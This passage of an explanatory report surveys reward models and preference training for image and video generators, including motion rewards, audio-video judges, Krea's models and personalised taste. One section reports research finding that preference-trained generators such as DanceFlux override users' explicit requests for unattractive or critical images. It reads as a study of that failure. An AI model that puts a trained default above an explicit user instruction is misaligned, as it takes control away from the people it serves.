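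Mi and colleagues instead built a scorer from the first eight layers of Wan2.1 and trained it on human labels for motion. Before they adjusted those layers, a simple network on top matched VideoReward's 79% accuracy on the portrait clips. After full training, accuracy averaged 84% across all noise levels. The comparison favours the new model because it was trained on the same kind of clips as the test.

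To train the generator, they stop denoising at a random step, score the unfinished latent and backpropagate through that step alone. They alternate this with ordinary training on real videos. A training step on all 81 frames takes 51 seconds and 67 gigabytes of memory, compared with 72 seconds and 55 gigabytes for the version that decodes and scores only the first frame.

On the team's own prompts, dynamic degree rose from 22 to 68. Ordinary fine-tuning on the real videos alone raised it to 44, so the reward accounts for only about half of the gain. Rewarding only the first third of the steps gave a dynamic degree of 51, while rewarding only the last third gave 44 but a better anatomy score. Rewarding all the steps gave the best scores on both measures. Thirty participants compared clips for 25 prompts and preferred the method to the three alternatives, including the one that scored the first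 frame.

Movement increased here because the labels were about motion. A latent reward can also reduce it, as Su, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *CoRe* when they trained a smaller version of Wan2.1 with a fixed latent reward for 1,000 steps.

| Steps | Reward | Dynamic degree | Image quality | Subject consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.636 | 68.1 | 67.9 | 96.4 |
| 500 | 0.673 | 54.2 | 67.1 | 97.0 |
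| 1,000 | 0.742 | 27.8 | 64.2 | 97.6 |

Consistency improved, but this may be partly because the subjects moved less. Another table in the paper gives a dynamic degree of 67.1 at step 500, so it is unclear when the decline occurred. Without ordinary training on real videos alongside the reward, the clips began to blur after about 15 steps and had collapsed by step 100.

Su and colleagues attribute this to the generator moving into a region of latents where the reward model had no training data. By step 500, the reward model scored generated clips at 0.75 on average and real ones at 0.55. They also note that the gradient takes a very short path from the latent reward to the generator, with no decoder in between.

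Their method, CoRe, retrains the scoring part of the reward model ten times for every update to the generator. It learns to rank good real videos above the generator's latest clips, and also above poor real videos. Without the poor ones, it could simply learn to tell real from generated. The generator then tries to match the score of a real video for the same prompt, and gains nothing from exceeding it:

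penalty = max(0, score of the real clip − score of the generated clip)

Another term keeps the internal features of the two clips close together.

After 600 steps, dynamic degree had risen to 86.7, and the average of six VBench measures from 81.4 to 84.1. The increase in movement accounts for all of that gain, since the other five measures fell slightly on average. CoRe clearly prevented the slide into still footage, but image quality dropped to 64.4, about as low as with the fixed reward.

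*Seedance 1.0* reports that updating its reward model in separate rounds was more stable than updating it constantly. Su and colleagues saw similar instability when they updated the reward model without their safeguards. In one run, dynamic degree fell from 83.7 at step 350 to 16.7 at step 450. Updating the reward model is evidently not enough if the generator can still raise its score without limit.

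### Video with sound

Many newer generators produce video and sound together, and people judge them as a whole. A clip can have sharp images and clean audio but footstep sounds that don't match the video. In *VA-Judger*, Huang, Tu and colleagues (2026) built a reward model that takes the prompt, video and audio together as input.

Their dataset has about 10,300 human comparisons for some 9,000 prompts. Annotators chose the better of two clips and named the qualities behind their choice. Most of the training comparisons show two clips from the same generator, made with different starting noise, because a reward model has to compare clips like these during training. These pairs are hard to judge. In a trial, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people on 80% of easy pairs but only 60% of hard ones. Huang and colleagues therefore used Gemini's explanations of hard pairs only when those explanations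 matched both the human choice and the annotators' reasons.

VA-Judger scores each clip on five qualities and then picks a winner. In its last stage of training, half of the reward is for picking the clip the annotator preferred. The other half is the share of the annotator's reasons that the scores support. If an annotator preferred a clip for its audio and for how well the audio fit the picture, and VA-Judger picked the same clip but scored it higher only on audio, the reward is (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75.

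On 1,150 test pairs, VA-Judger agreed with people 68.4% of the time. Its accuracy was 76.3% on easy pairs, 66.0% on hard pairs and 63.4% on clips from commercial generators absent from its training data. VideoReward, which receives no sound, reached 54.3% overall and 48.4% on the commercial clips. A weighted vote of seven automatic measures, including VideoReward, reached 58.7%.

Huang and colleagues then used VA-Judger to retrain LTX-2, an open generator for video with sound. Twenty people compared three versions on 200 prompts. They chose the VA-Judger version 62.3% of the time, a version trained on a mixture of separate measures (OmniNFT) 27.6% of the time, and the original 10.1% of the time.

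The VA-Judger version did worse than OmniNFT on one measure of the offset between sound and picture, scoring 0.592 against 0.226 (lower is better). Huang and colleagues point out that OmniNFT trained on that measure. But the original LTX-2 scored 0.430 without training on it, so synchronisation may really have got worse. Another measure of alignment between sound and picture improved from 0.192 to 0.228.

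*JavisDiT++* (February 2026), an audio-video generator, includes a version of DPO that combines several automatic rewards. In blind comparisons on 100 prompts, it produced over 25% more clips that people favoured than the same model without DPO. The best way of combining the rewards also reduced the offset between sound and picture from 0.807 to 0.776, but two others increased it slightly. ByteDance's *Seedance 2.0* (April 2026) cites RewardDance and DanceGRPO, although the citations alone don't show that the company trained the model with either.

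## Asking for ugly images: a test of whether preference training overrides the user

Most tests of preference training use prompts that an attractive picture would satisfy, so they can't show what happens when someone wants an unattractive one. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked image generators for blur, clashing colours, bad lighting and misery, then checked whether the pictures came out that way and whether reward models scored them well for it. Their ICML position paper, *Position: Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression*, argues that training towards one general standard of beauty takes control away from the people who use generators.

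People can have good reasons to ask for ugly images. An anti-war picture shouldn't look cheerful, and Guo and colleagues mention Dada, the art movement that responded to the horror of the First World War with deliberate ugliness. They exclude accidental faults and unsafe content, so the test covers only ugliness that a user explicitly requested.

### How the test works

Guo and colleagues started with 300 captions from COCO, a public collection of captioned everyday photographs. For each caption, they picked two to four of 12 qualities from VisionReward, such as lighting, colour and detail, and looked up how VisionReward's rating guidelines describe a bad result. A language model then worked these descriptions into the caption. For example, a caption about a fire hydrant became a request for a dark picture with warped shapes.

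Ten generators each made an ordinary picture from the original caption and an altered picture from the new prompt. A language model judged which of the two fitted the new prompt better, and Guo and colleagues checked its judgments against those of people.

Few users would ask for several faults at once like this. The results show what happens when beauty and the prompt clearly conflict, but not how often real users run into this.

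### What the reward models preferred

Guo and colleagues gave six preference models pairs of ordinary and altered pictures, along with the new prompt. For comparison, they also tested GPT-5 and two networks without preference training, CLIP and BLIP, which measure how well a picture matches a text. They counted the language model's choice as the right answer and left out ties.

| Scorer | Right answers | AUROC |
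|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 96.5% | 0.888 |
| CLIP | 91.3% | 0.810 |
| GPT-5 | 85.3% | – |
| PickScore | 85.1% | 0.713 |
| HPS | 83.5% | 0.650 |
| ImageReward | 76.2% | 0.709 |
| MPS | 70.6% | 0.580 |
| HPSv2.1 | 56.5% | 0.534 |
| HPSv3 | 38.1% | 0.385 |

HPSv3 usually scored the ordinary picture higher than the one the prompt described. When a prompt asked for a noisy picture with poor lighting, HPSv3 gave 0.17 to the picture that matched and 11.56 to the one that didn't. CLIP and BLIP rarely made this mistake, so the prompts weren't too difficult for such networks.

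The percentages make most of the scorers look better than they are. CLIP's accuracy and F1 score (a second measure in the paper) together imply that the altered picture was the right answer in about nine pairs out of ten. Always picking the altered picture would therefore work about as well as CLIP and better than every preference model. BLIP's figures imply a much lower share, so one of them may be a misprint.

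AUROC is a better guide because a scorer can't raise it just by favouring the more common answer. A value of 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. By this measure, PickScore and ImageReward are clearly better than guessing, HPSv2.1 is barely better than guessing, and HPSv3 is worse than guessing.

The scorers may differ because they learned from the choices of different groups of people. HPS and PickScore learned from people choosing among pictures for their own prompts, and someone who asks for a blurry photograph will tend to pick the blurry one. HPSv2.1's poor result looks like a direct consequence of the rule that made HPSv2's hired raters put attractiveness before fit to the prompt. HPSv3's data includes many of the same comparisons, and Guo and colleagues also blame the filtering that removed pairs on which raters disagreed. But six scorers that differ in many other ways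 are not enough to confirm this explanation, and ImageReward, which also learned from hired raters, has about the same AUROC as PickScore.

Mannering and colleagues found a smaller effect of this kind in their study of how people rank faces. Participants were biased towards attractive faces, and asking them about image quality instead of "aesthetic preference" reduced the bias but did not remove it.

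### Negative emotions

In a more controlled test, Guo and colleagues had Google's generator Nano Banana make a happy picture and then edit it to show sadness, anger or fear. Everything else was supposed to stay the same. The scorers then compared the happy picture with an edited one, using a prompt describing the negative emotion. The table shows how often each scorer chose the picture with the requested emotion.

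| Scorer | Sadness | Fear | Anger |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 95% | 79% | 96% |
| HPSv2 | 88% | 64% | 70% |
| ImageReward | 77% | 49% | 55% |
| HPSv3 | 44% | 32% | 19% |

When the prompt asked for anger, HPSv3 chose the happy picture 81% of the time. This may be partly because the happy picture was always the original, while the others had gone through an extra round of editing that could have left small faults. Starting with an angry picture and editing it to look happy would show how much this matters. But editing faults alone don't easily explain why HPSv3 did so much worse on anger than on sadness, since the angry and sad versions were edited in the same way.

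### Photographs and paintings

Guo and colleagues also collected 2,928 photographs with deliberate effects such as painterly blur and ghostly movement. They report on their conference poster that HPSv3 scored clean but wrong pictures 5.9 points higher than these photographs. Under the plain Bradley–Terry rule, a gap that large predicts that more than 99% of people would choose the clean picture.

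The evidence from paintings is weaker. HPSv3 gave Edvard Munch's *The Scream* 5.23 and Henri Matisse's *Luxe, Calme et Volupté* 1.73, while Nano Banana's ordinary pictures averaged 12.1. Guo and colleagues also scored about 10,000 paintings from LAPIS, a dataset for studying personal taste in art. The paintings scored well below generated images, and some reward models ranked them below even the images from early generators such as Stable Diffusion 1.4 and DALL-E mini.

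Most preference models learned from generated images, so their low scores for paintings may be unreliable. Guo and colleagues argue that the reason for the low scores doesn't matter, because a generator trained on them will learn to avoid such styles. But Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO compare pictures made for the same prompt, so they discourage a painterly style only if it scores lower than a glossy picture of the same subject. Comparing *The Scream* with the average score for unrelated pictures doesn't test this. The photograph comparison is closer to what happens in training.

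### What the generators made

The next table shows how often the judge found that the altered picture fitted the new prompt better than the ordinary picture did, counting even a slight advantage as a success. The last two columns use HPSv3 scores against the original caption as a rough measure of conventional polish. A generator that makes an ugly picture on request should show a large fall and a low final score.

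| Generator | Success | Fall in HPSv3 score | Final HPSv3 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX Dev | 56.0% | 3.2 | 9.1 |
| DanceFlux | 36.3% | 1.1 | 12.8 |
| PrefFlux | 59.7% | 2.8 | 10.2 |
| FLUX Krea | 78.3% | 4.4 | 7.7 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 71.7% | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| Playground | 58.0% | 4.2 | 7.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 70.7% | 5.2 | 6.5 |
| The same, trained on GenEval | 72.3% | 4.9 | 6.6 |
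| The same, trained on PickScore | 68.7% | 2.8 | 10.7 |
| Nano Banana | 99.0% | 9.4 | 2.7 |

DanceFlux, the version of FLUX trained with DanceGRPO, is the clearest failure. For about 64% of prompts, its altered picture fitted the request no better than its ordinary one. It was also worse than FLUX Dev at producing angry faces, scoring 0.27 against 0.51 on BLIP's measure of whether a face looked angry, but better at happy faces, scoring 0.61 against 0.50.

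DanceFlux might have failed because it never arrived at an ugly composition. To check, Guo and colleagues had it rework pictures that Nano Banana had already made ugly. Although the prompt still specified an ugly image, DanceFlux raised the HPSv3 score by 3.1 points. FLUX Krea raised it by 2.2, so it also made the pictures less ugly.

Guo and colleagues also tried prompts for social criticism, on subjects such as war, pollution, censorship and inequality. DanceFlux's anti-war picture was clean and even slightly warm in mood. On the poster, they report that HPSv3 scored DanceFlux's picture higher than FLUX Krea's in 20 out of 20 pairs. They do not score how critical a picture is, because they consider that judgement too subjective, and they ask readers to look at the pictures themselves. That is reasonable, but it makes this part of the evidence illustrative.

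### Is preference training itself to blame?

The results in Guo and colleagues' table are more mixed than their conclusion that preference-trained generators generally follow these prompts worst within each model family. DanceFlux and Playground did significantly worse than their comparison models, but Playground differs from Stable Diffusion XL in more than its preference training. Training on PickScore lowered the success rate by two percentage points (six of 300 prompts), which was not statistically significant (p = 0.57). PrefFlux, another preference-trained version of FLUX, did slightly better than FLUX Dev.

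The PickScore result doesn't fully rule out that preference training overrides the user. After training, the generator responded to the request about as often, but the pictures came out less ugly. The altered pictures scored 10.7 for polish instead of 6.5, and the judge's ratings of the chosen qualities also moved significantly towards the conventional. The success rate doesn't reflect this change because any small advantage counted as a success.

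FLUX Krea had the best success rate in its family, even though Krea also tuned it to a preference. It started from a rawer version of FLUX than FLUX Dev, so its lead doesn't measure the effect of Krea's training. Guo and colleagues suggest that it did well because of that starting point and lighter, less general preference training. Nano Banana did best of all. Its results show that one generator can make highly polished pictures by default and ugly ones when asked. They don't show that preference training is harmless, because Nano Banana's training isn't public.

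In another experiment, Mannering and colleagues used the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face" and adjusted the starting noise over 20 rounds to raise the HPSv2.1 score. A separate network rated the attractiveness of the faces from 0 to 1. The average rating rose from 0.15 to 0.87 for the generator PixArt-α and from 0.49 to 0.69 for SDXL-Turbo. HPSv2.1 is supposed to take the prompt into account, yet its score rose as the images moved away from what the prompt asked for. As in Hwang and colleagues' test with the LAION score, this happened without any retraining.

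So preference training can override an explicit request, but it doesn't have to. How much it does depends on which scorer the developers use and how strongly they optimise the generator for it. A scorer can also favour attractive images by default without overriding the user. PickScore gives higher scores to attractive faces when the caption is just "a photo of a face", but when a prompt asks for something ugly, it usually gives the matching picture the higher score.

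Mannering and colleagues propose a correction based on this difference. They argue that a score should depend on attractiveness only when the prompt mentions it. Their method measures the attractiveness of each face and subtracts its estimated effect from the score. For HPSv3 scores of faces made by Stable Diffusion 3.5, this reduced the correlation with attractiveness from 0.33 to 0.09. The method only works for a bias that somebody has already identified and can measure, and nobody has a measure for everything that makes a picture unconventional.

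### Value capture and reversed alignment

Guo and colleagues also make a philosophical argument about what a single score does to taste. They take the idea of value capture from the philosopher Nguyen (2024), in *Value Capture*. It happens when

1. someone has values that are rich, subtle or still developing,
2. their surroundings offer a simplified, often numerical version of those values, and
3. the simplified version comes to dominate their decisions without being adapted to their situation.

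Nguyen opens with a couple who ruin a long holiday with friends by skipping operas and dinners to meet the step targets on their fitness trackers. They had presumably never decided that steps mattered more than friendship, but they had a clear count of their steps and no measure of friendship. According to Guo and colleagues, reward models similarly replace the goal of making good pictures with that of making pictures that score highly, and users lose their say over what counts as good.

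The comparison needs some care because Nguyen doesn't count every use of a metric as value capture. Someone who follows a step count but regularly asks whether it is making them healthier, and drops it if not, is keeping the proxy under control. Nguyen also separates value capture from perverse incentives. When law school rankings became popular, many schools changed their priorities because a lower rank meant fewer students and donations, even if their staff still valued other things. Many applicants, however, came to care about the rank itself, which is value capture.

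A generator trained on HPSv3 has no rich values to lose, so it isn't captured in this sense. Its developers might be, if they come to treat a higher score as what "better" means. They aren't captured if they use the score as a proxy, having people check the results and changing scorers when the pictures get worse, or if they know the score is flawed and are responding to an incentive, such as a place on a leaderboard. Guo and colleagues tested scorers and generators, not developers, so their experiments can't show which of these cases applies.

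They also rest much of their case on autonomy, the part of the theory Nguyen is least sure about. People often adopt a metric willingly, and most values come from other people anyway. Nguyen's main objection is that a standardised value fits individuals badly. In one of Nguyen's examples, trying to climb harder rock routes brought only misery, while aiming for elegant movement made climbing enjoyable again. This argument applies better to reward models. An illustrator working on a book about grief needs a different standard from a shop selling shoes, and a fixed general score can't adapt to either.

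Guo and colleagues call it "reversed alignment" when users adapt to the model. On their poster, they describe two loops. In the private loop, a user asks for blur or grief, gets something glossy, and gradually learns to expect and ask for gloss. In the public loop, polished pictures fill social media, audiences start to see them as normal, and their votes then train the next reward model.

Both loops are plausible, but the paper has no evidence that either is happening. None of its experiments follows users over time. A fairly simple study could test the private loop by giving some people DanceFlux and others FLUX Krea for a few months, then asking both groups to write prompts for a generator that follows prompts closely. If the DanceFlux group asked for fewer unusual pictures than before and the other group didn't, that would support the claim. Users who don't get what they asked for may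 instead switch to another generator.

The experiments don't show the developers' motives. Guo and colleagues suggest that developers may suppress unpleasant images to protect their reputations, and they call the result "aesthetic authoritarianism". But they also say that censorship was probably not the intention, and DanceFlux came out of research on a training algorithm. A badly chosen reward is enough to explain the images.

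### Does a popular default serve most users?

An obvious objection to Guo and colleagues is that most people want attractive pictures. Someone who types "a dog on a beach" probably doesn't want a blurry dog under a grey sky, and a company with millions of users has to choose some default. It may be reasonable to choose one that pleases most of them, even if a few artists find the results too polished.

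Guo and colleagues agree that a system may favour general taste by default, as long as it follows the user when a prompt clearly asks for something else. On the project page, they say that fidelity to instructions should take priority over general preference. They add that overriding a request inconveniences a minority of users and also tells them that their taste is wrong. They deny that serving this minority makes ordinary pictures worse, since Nano Banana and GPT-Image already follow such requests and still make good ordinary pictures.

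The last point is the best supported, since Nano Banana's success rate and the high scores of its ordinary pictures leave little reason to think most users would lose anything. The argument for a popular default therefore justifies attractive pictures for vague prompts, but not DanceFlux's response to explicit ones. Some prompts fall between vague and explicit. A request for "a dark, blurry street" could mean a moody photograph that most people would admire or a bad one, so a generator may produce the wrong kind.

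Others object to the default itself. Helliwell (2024), in *Aesthetic Value and the AI Alignment Problem*, argues that people should not want AI to match human values fully when it comes to beauty. *We Built a Salon, We Called It Alignment* (2026) gives a historical reason. A reward model fitted to Parisian taste in the 1860s would have scored Édouard Manet's *Olympia* below ordinary academic paintings, and the paper argues that important new movements have typically begun with this kind of rejection. Following explicit requests wouldn't solve this, because nobody can ask for a style that doesn't exist yet. But most rejected pictures never became important, so a developer would still need some way to pick out the few that matter.

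Guo and colleagues call for a setting that lets users who already know what they want control how strongly general taste affects the picture. Reward guidance already has such a setting, but developers who retrain a generator would have to offer the original model as well. Guo and colleagues also got good results with FLUX Krea by adding negative guidance, which steers a picture away from a list of unwanted qualities. Some of these pictures were uglier than Nano Banana's, but the method needed careful tuning, a burden for users who have already described the picture they want.

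## Krea: training an image model to a chosen taste

A developer can choose a particular taste and train the generator to match it, instead of giving users a control for general taste. Krea, a San Francisco company that sells tools for making images and video, did this in 2025 with FLUX.1 Krea. It wanted to avoid the "AI look", the smooth, saturated and polished style that many generators produce by default. Krea designed its next model, Krea 2, to produce a wide range of styles and give users several ways to choose among them.

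### Krea's explanation of the AI look

*BFL & Krea Release Major Open-Source Image Model Focused on Ultra-Realistic Details*, a blog post that paraphrases Krea's account, describes the AI look as waxy skin, overly blurred backgrounds and bland compositions. It attributes this look partly to benchmarks such as GenEval, which don't measure whether a picture looks good.

Krea also blames the scorers that developers use to choose training images and evaluate generators, including the LAION predictor, PickScore, ImageReward and HPSv2. Many of them are versions of CLIP that shrink every image to 224 by 224 pixels. A 1024 by 1024 image loses about 95% of its pixels, so skin pores and film grain can disappear before the network scores it. Krea adds that the LAION predictor favours bright images and images with women, blurred backgrounds or soft textures.

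According to *Pre-training and Post-training of image generation model* (2025), a short summary of Krea's findings, mixing different people's tastes led to simple symmetrical compositions, soft textures and a collapse in colour grading. Krea saw such effects when it trained on public preference datasets, but mixed tastes may not be the cause. Pick-a-Pic's images are dated and often have unnatural colours, so training on them could produce bland pictures even if every voter had the same taste.

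### How opposed tastes can average to a bland choice

Suppose two equally large groups vote on three pictures of a woman reading. Their hidden scores under the Bradley–Terry rule are:

| Picture | Group A | Group B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spare line drawing | 3 | −3 | 0 |
| Grainy film photograph | −3 | 3 | 0 |
| Soft, evenly lit portrait | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Group A chooses the drawing over the portrait 88% of the time, and group B does so 2% of the time. In the pooled votes, the drawing gets 45% against the portrait. The photograph also gets 45% against the portrait, and it ties with the drawing. A reward model fitted to these votes scores the portrait 0.2 points above the other two.

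If the original generator makes the three pictures equally often, training with a KL penalty of β = 0.1 raises the portrait's share to 79%. At β = 0.01, the generator makes almost only the portrait, even though it is nobody's favourite. The generator would make the drawing nearly every time if it were trained on group A's votes alone at β = 0.1.

The compromise portrait wins here because both groups find it tolerable. If each group gave it −1 instead of 1, the drawing and the photograph would each beat it in 55% of votes, and the portrait's share at β = 0.1 would fall to 6%. The groups also have to be similar in size. If 60% of the voters belonged to group A, the drawing would win most of its votes against both other pictures, so pooling would favour the majority's style. Krea's explanation is therefore plausible for vague prompts that divide tastes fairly evenly, but pooled votes don't always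 lead to a bland result.

### FLUX.1 Krea

Krea needed a base model that nobody had tuned to produce attractive images. Black Forest Labs, the company behind FLUX, supplied one called flux-dev-raw. Weights & Biases' *Krea releases the open weights for FLUX.1 Krea* gives its size as 12 billion parameters. Its images were less polished than those of finished generators and ranged from rough to beautiful, but it could already produce coherent structures and readable text.

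Krea first fine-tuned this model on hand-picked images that met its own standards and on good outputs from its earlier model, Krea 1, which made the results more stable. Krea then ran several rounds of preference optimisation with a method called TPO. The annotators knew the model's strengths and weaknesses well, and Krea collected their choices to match a clear artistic direction. Fewer than a million examples were enough, and Krea found that their quality mattered more than their number.

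Krea calls this approach "the art of mode collapse". A generator should first learn as many styles as possible, including bad ones, so that a user can later tell it what to avoid. Preference training then deliberately narrows the range of styles. Krea argues for training to a single taste only where quality is subjective. For anatomy, lettering and fit to the prompt, where a picture can be right or wrong, it still recommends large and varied data.

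There is little outside evidence for the result. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]* reports that the model beat earlier open generators in human preference tests and matched closed ones such as FLUX1.1 [pro], but Black Forest Labs co-developed the model and sells commercial licences for it. In a more independent test by Guo and colleagues, FLUX Krea followed requests for unattractive pictures more often than the other FLUX versions did.

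Neither result shows that choosing one taste made the difference, because Krea changed the base model, the training images and the annotators together. A cleaner test would have a large and varied group of people label Krea's image pairs too, then train a second copy of flux-dev-raw on the pooled labels. If the second copy drifted back towards symmetrical compositions and soft skin, that would be good evidence for Krea's explanation.

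### Krea 2: keeping the imperfect pictures

Krea has since retired FLUX.1 Krea from its own service. In May 2026 it launched Krea 2, the first foundation model it had built from scratch. Black Forest Labs had advertised FLUX.1 Krea as "opinionated", but Krea (2026) wanted its technology to feel "raw, flexible, unopinionated, and unconstrained".

*Krea 2 Technical Report* (Lee, Millon and colleagues, 2026) explains how the company prepared the data. The first training stages used billions of images, and Krea removed only certain kinds:

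- duplicates and subjects that appeared too often
- images that a vision-language model repeatedly failed to describe properly
- images that taught the generator unwanted habits, such as flat backgrounds and borders
- images too complex to learn at low resolution
- images made by AI

Krea used aesthetic and quality scores only at higher resolutions, and only to discard extremely poor images, whereas LAION's cut-offs kept only the top half of the collection or less. Krea also didn't show the generator high-scoring images more often. Lee and colleagues argue that a scorer can wrongly penalize deliberate motion blur, and that even a bad picture is useful if its caption describes it accurately, because a user can then steer the generator away from such images.

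Krea excluded AI-generated images from pretraining because even a small proportion biased the generator's output. Such images tend to be easier to learn from than real ones, and Lee and colleagues say this limits how good the generator can become. The ban doesn't extend to later stages, because they compare the generator's own images.

Krea brings taste back in by fine-tuning the generator on a small, hand-picked set of beautiful images. This step also corrected strong saturation and texture problems that were common in the earlier versions. Krea's explanation of the AI look doesn't fully account for these problems, because those versions had no preference training and had learned from data with only light quality filtering. Scorers and pooled votes therefore can't be the only source of oversaturated pictures. Strong classifier-free guidance may be another.

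### How Krea 2 uses preferences

Preference optimisation then has two stages. The first uses many synthetic preference pairs, most of which include at least one picture from the current version of the generator. The second uses only choices made in house by people who know the model's quirks.

The generator tended to get worse at producing both images of a pair, as Fu and colleagues had found with Diffusion-DPO. Lee and colleagues point out that this would be fine if both images were worse than the generator's usual output, but often they aren't. The generator drifted away from what it had learned in pretraining, and fine-grained artifacts appeared. Krea's version of DPO, called STPO, changes the formula and adds a second loss to limit the drift. Lee and colleagues describe it only in outline, so other teams can't easily test it.

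The last stage is reinforcement learning in the style of GRPO, with four rewards:

- general appeal, scored by a vision-language model that Krea fine-tuned on the data from the previous stage
- fit to the prompt
- correct lettering
- freedom from artifacts and structural errors

So Krea didn't give up on reward models. It replaced the public ones with one trained on its own preferences.

To measure how well an image matches its prompt, software splits the prompt into requirements that a model can check one by one. A prompt for a red bicycle beside two yellow doors might become four questions, about the bicycle, its colour, the number of doors and their colour. Krea added the artifact reward because training on appeal and prompt match alone produced pictures that looked plausible at first glance but had extra fingers or malformed limbs. Ordinary vision-language judges often missed these faults,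 which is consistent with Hong and colleagues' tests of existing scorers.

Krea also kept checking which prompts were still useful for training. If all the pictures generated from a prompt scored about the same, Krea used that prompt less often or dropped it.

### Variety from prompts and reference images

Krea 2 comes with a language model that expands short prompts into detailed descriptions. Krea trained this prompt expander partly on the quality of the resulting pictures, and it began to give different requests the same safe, high-scoring style. To prevent this, the researchers added a reward for variety, which measures how much the pictures in a group differ in the embeddings of the vision network DINOv3. Variety soon collapsed when they gradually reduced this reward's weight, so they kept the reward active throughout training.

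A prompt expander, the software that rewrites the prompt, can therefore create a house style even if the generator can draw in many styles. A comparison of Krea 2's range with another generator's should include tests with the expander both on and off.

Users can also upload pictures in the style they want. They can mix several references, set how strongly each one counts, and choose how much the pictures in a batch should vary. The hard part was separating style from content, because the subject of a reference picture tended to appear in the result. Since users show the generator their taste for each job, it doesn't need to learn one taste for everybody.

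Krea also varies the strength of preference training between versions. According to Cloudflare's *Krea 2 Large*, the large version has "softer post-training" than the medium one and makes rawer, more textured pictures. The large version is also more than twice the size, so the lighter training may not explain the whole difference. Krea offers a base version called Raw for people who want to train a model to their own taste.

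### What a leaderboard can show about Krea 2

Lee and colleagues report that Krea 2 ranks among the top ten text-to-image models on the leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, and second among models from independent labs. The leaderboard ranks models by blind votes between pairs of images, so it is better evidence of general appeal than Krea's own examples.

But the ranking measures the pooled preference that Krea blames for the AI look. A high place shows that many voters like Krea 2's pictures, while a low one could mean that the pictures are bad or that their styles are unusual. Testing Krea's main claim would require people with different tastes to use several generators for their own projects, without knowing which was which, and say how close each came to the style they wanted.

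Krea describes Krea 3, released in October 2026, as an image editing model that changes only what the user asks for. gen-ai.news' *Krea launched Krea 3 for fast and precise image editing* (2026) reports that an edit takes under 8 seconds and costs $0.03, and that customers can train the model on a particular product, person or style. The model's default taste probably matters less for editing, because the customer's picture already sets the style. Krea 3's technical report also presents it as a model for fast, cheap editing, so it doesn't replace Krea 2's methods for making pictures in many styles.

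### Learning each user's taste

If pooling is the problem, a developer could also model each user's taste separately. In *A New Krea*, the company's funding announcement, Perez and Rodriguez promised models that would learn each user's preferences and improve with use. Midjourney, a commercial image generator, already offers personal profiles. A user picks favourites from a series of image pairs, and the service shifts its pictures towards those choices. Midjourney has published little about how this works, so outsiders can't easily tell how well a profile captures someone's taste.

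One person rarely supplies enough choices to train a network from the beginning. Researchers therefore usually start with a general predictor and adapt it, and Li, Po and colleagues (2025), in *AesBiasBench*, describe several ways to do this. One of the earliest adds a personal correction:

personal score = general score + correction for this user

If the general predictor scores a grainy photograph 5 and similar pictures suggest that this user rates grainy pictures 2 points higher than most people, the personal score is 7. For someone with average taste, the correction is small and mistakes in it do little harm, but someone with unusual taste depends on it much more.

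Goree, Khoo and Crandall (2023), in *Correct for Whom?*, tested whether personalisation serves people equally. They asked people to choose between pairs of photographs from AADB, a dataset with existing aesthetic ratings. The dataset's shared ratings matched some people's choices significantly better than others', and so did predictions personalised from a few examples. It was also hard to predict when and for whom the shared ratings would be right. An average accuracy of 75% could mean 90% for half the users and 60% for the other half, so a developer of personal profiles should report results for each user. Goree and colleagues advise against using benchmark datasets to evaluate personalised predictors at all.

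### Which groups vision-language models match

A simpler way to personalise is to describe the user to a vision-language model and ask it to judge accordingly. Li and colleagues tested this with 19 models, most of them from 2024, on 31,220 images from PARA, a dataset with ratings by 438 people whose age, gender and education are known. The models judged each image's technical quality, its appeal and the emotion it evoked, with and without a description of the viewer.

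When the prompt gave no description, the models' judgements of quality and appeal were often closest to those of women, people aged 22 to 25 and people with a university education. Their judgements of emotion were also closest to women's by default, but shifted towards men's when the prompt stated a gender.

These results show the direction of the bias more clearly than its size. The alignment score is a group's similarity to the model minus the average similarity in its category. If the similarity were 0.62 for women and 0.60 for men, women would rank as the best match despite the tiny difference. The formulas also compare genders, age groups and education levels separately, so the results don't show that young university-educated women, as a combined group, match best. The age groups in the test stop at 40, so it doesn't measure how well the models match older people.

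Adding a description often strengthened stereotypes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, predicted fear more often for women, younger people and people with less education. Larger models in the InternVL2.5 series showed less of this bias than smaller ones. The bias measure counts any difference between groups, even if the groups actually react differently, so Li and colleagues also compared the answers with human ratings. Age and gender are a poor substitute for a user's own choices, because two women of 24 can disagree about grainy photographs.

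### Two designers build their own judge

Individual artists can also write a reward for a single project. In *Training AI to Paint with Code*, the designer Narreddi (2026) describes working with a friend, Cameron Franz, to train a language model to write programs that paint watercolours. A user can then edit the program, whereas an ordinary generated image is hard to edit.

Their first reward combined nine signals, including HPSv3 and several AI judges of technique, depth and beauty. The total stalled at about 0.65, and every flower was flat clip art with five rounded petals. Scores from five of the judges were so closely correlated (0.85 to 0.95) that the reward in effect counted one judge five times. The reward for program length made up about a third of the total and stopped being informative by step 30.

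Narreddi then rated 1,664 of the generated paintings by hand as "love", "okay" or "nope". Only 117 of them reached the top level, and these became the core of a pool of 581 reference pictures. A judge model compared each new painting with two random references and picked the better watercolour. The new reward was

reward = 0.05 × program runs + 0.05 × length is acceptable + 0.30 × HPSv3 + 0.60 × share of comparisons won

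Suppose a painting passes both checks, has an HPSv3 score of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and beats one of its two references. Its reward is 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.15 + 0.30 = 0.55.

With this formula, the score passed 0.65 three times as fast and kept improving, while the programs shrank from 13,500 tokens to under 2,000. But the two formulas measure different things, so a 0.65 under the new one doesn't mean the paintings were as good as those that scored 0.65 under the old one. A blind comparison of paintings from the two runs would show which were better.

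Narreddi's taste also has less influence on this reward than one might expect from the hand ratings. The ratings determine which pictures a new painting has to beat, but the comparison is made by the judge model. HPSv3, which reflects the taste of its own raters, also went from 10% of the reward to 30%. A painting could beat a picture that Narreddi loved by being glossier. Narreddi planned to train a small reward model on the ratings next, but the project didn't get that far.

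## Film and television workers paid to rate AI output

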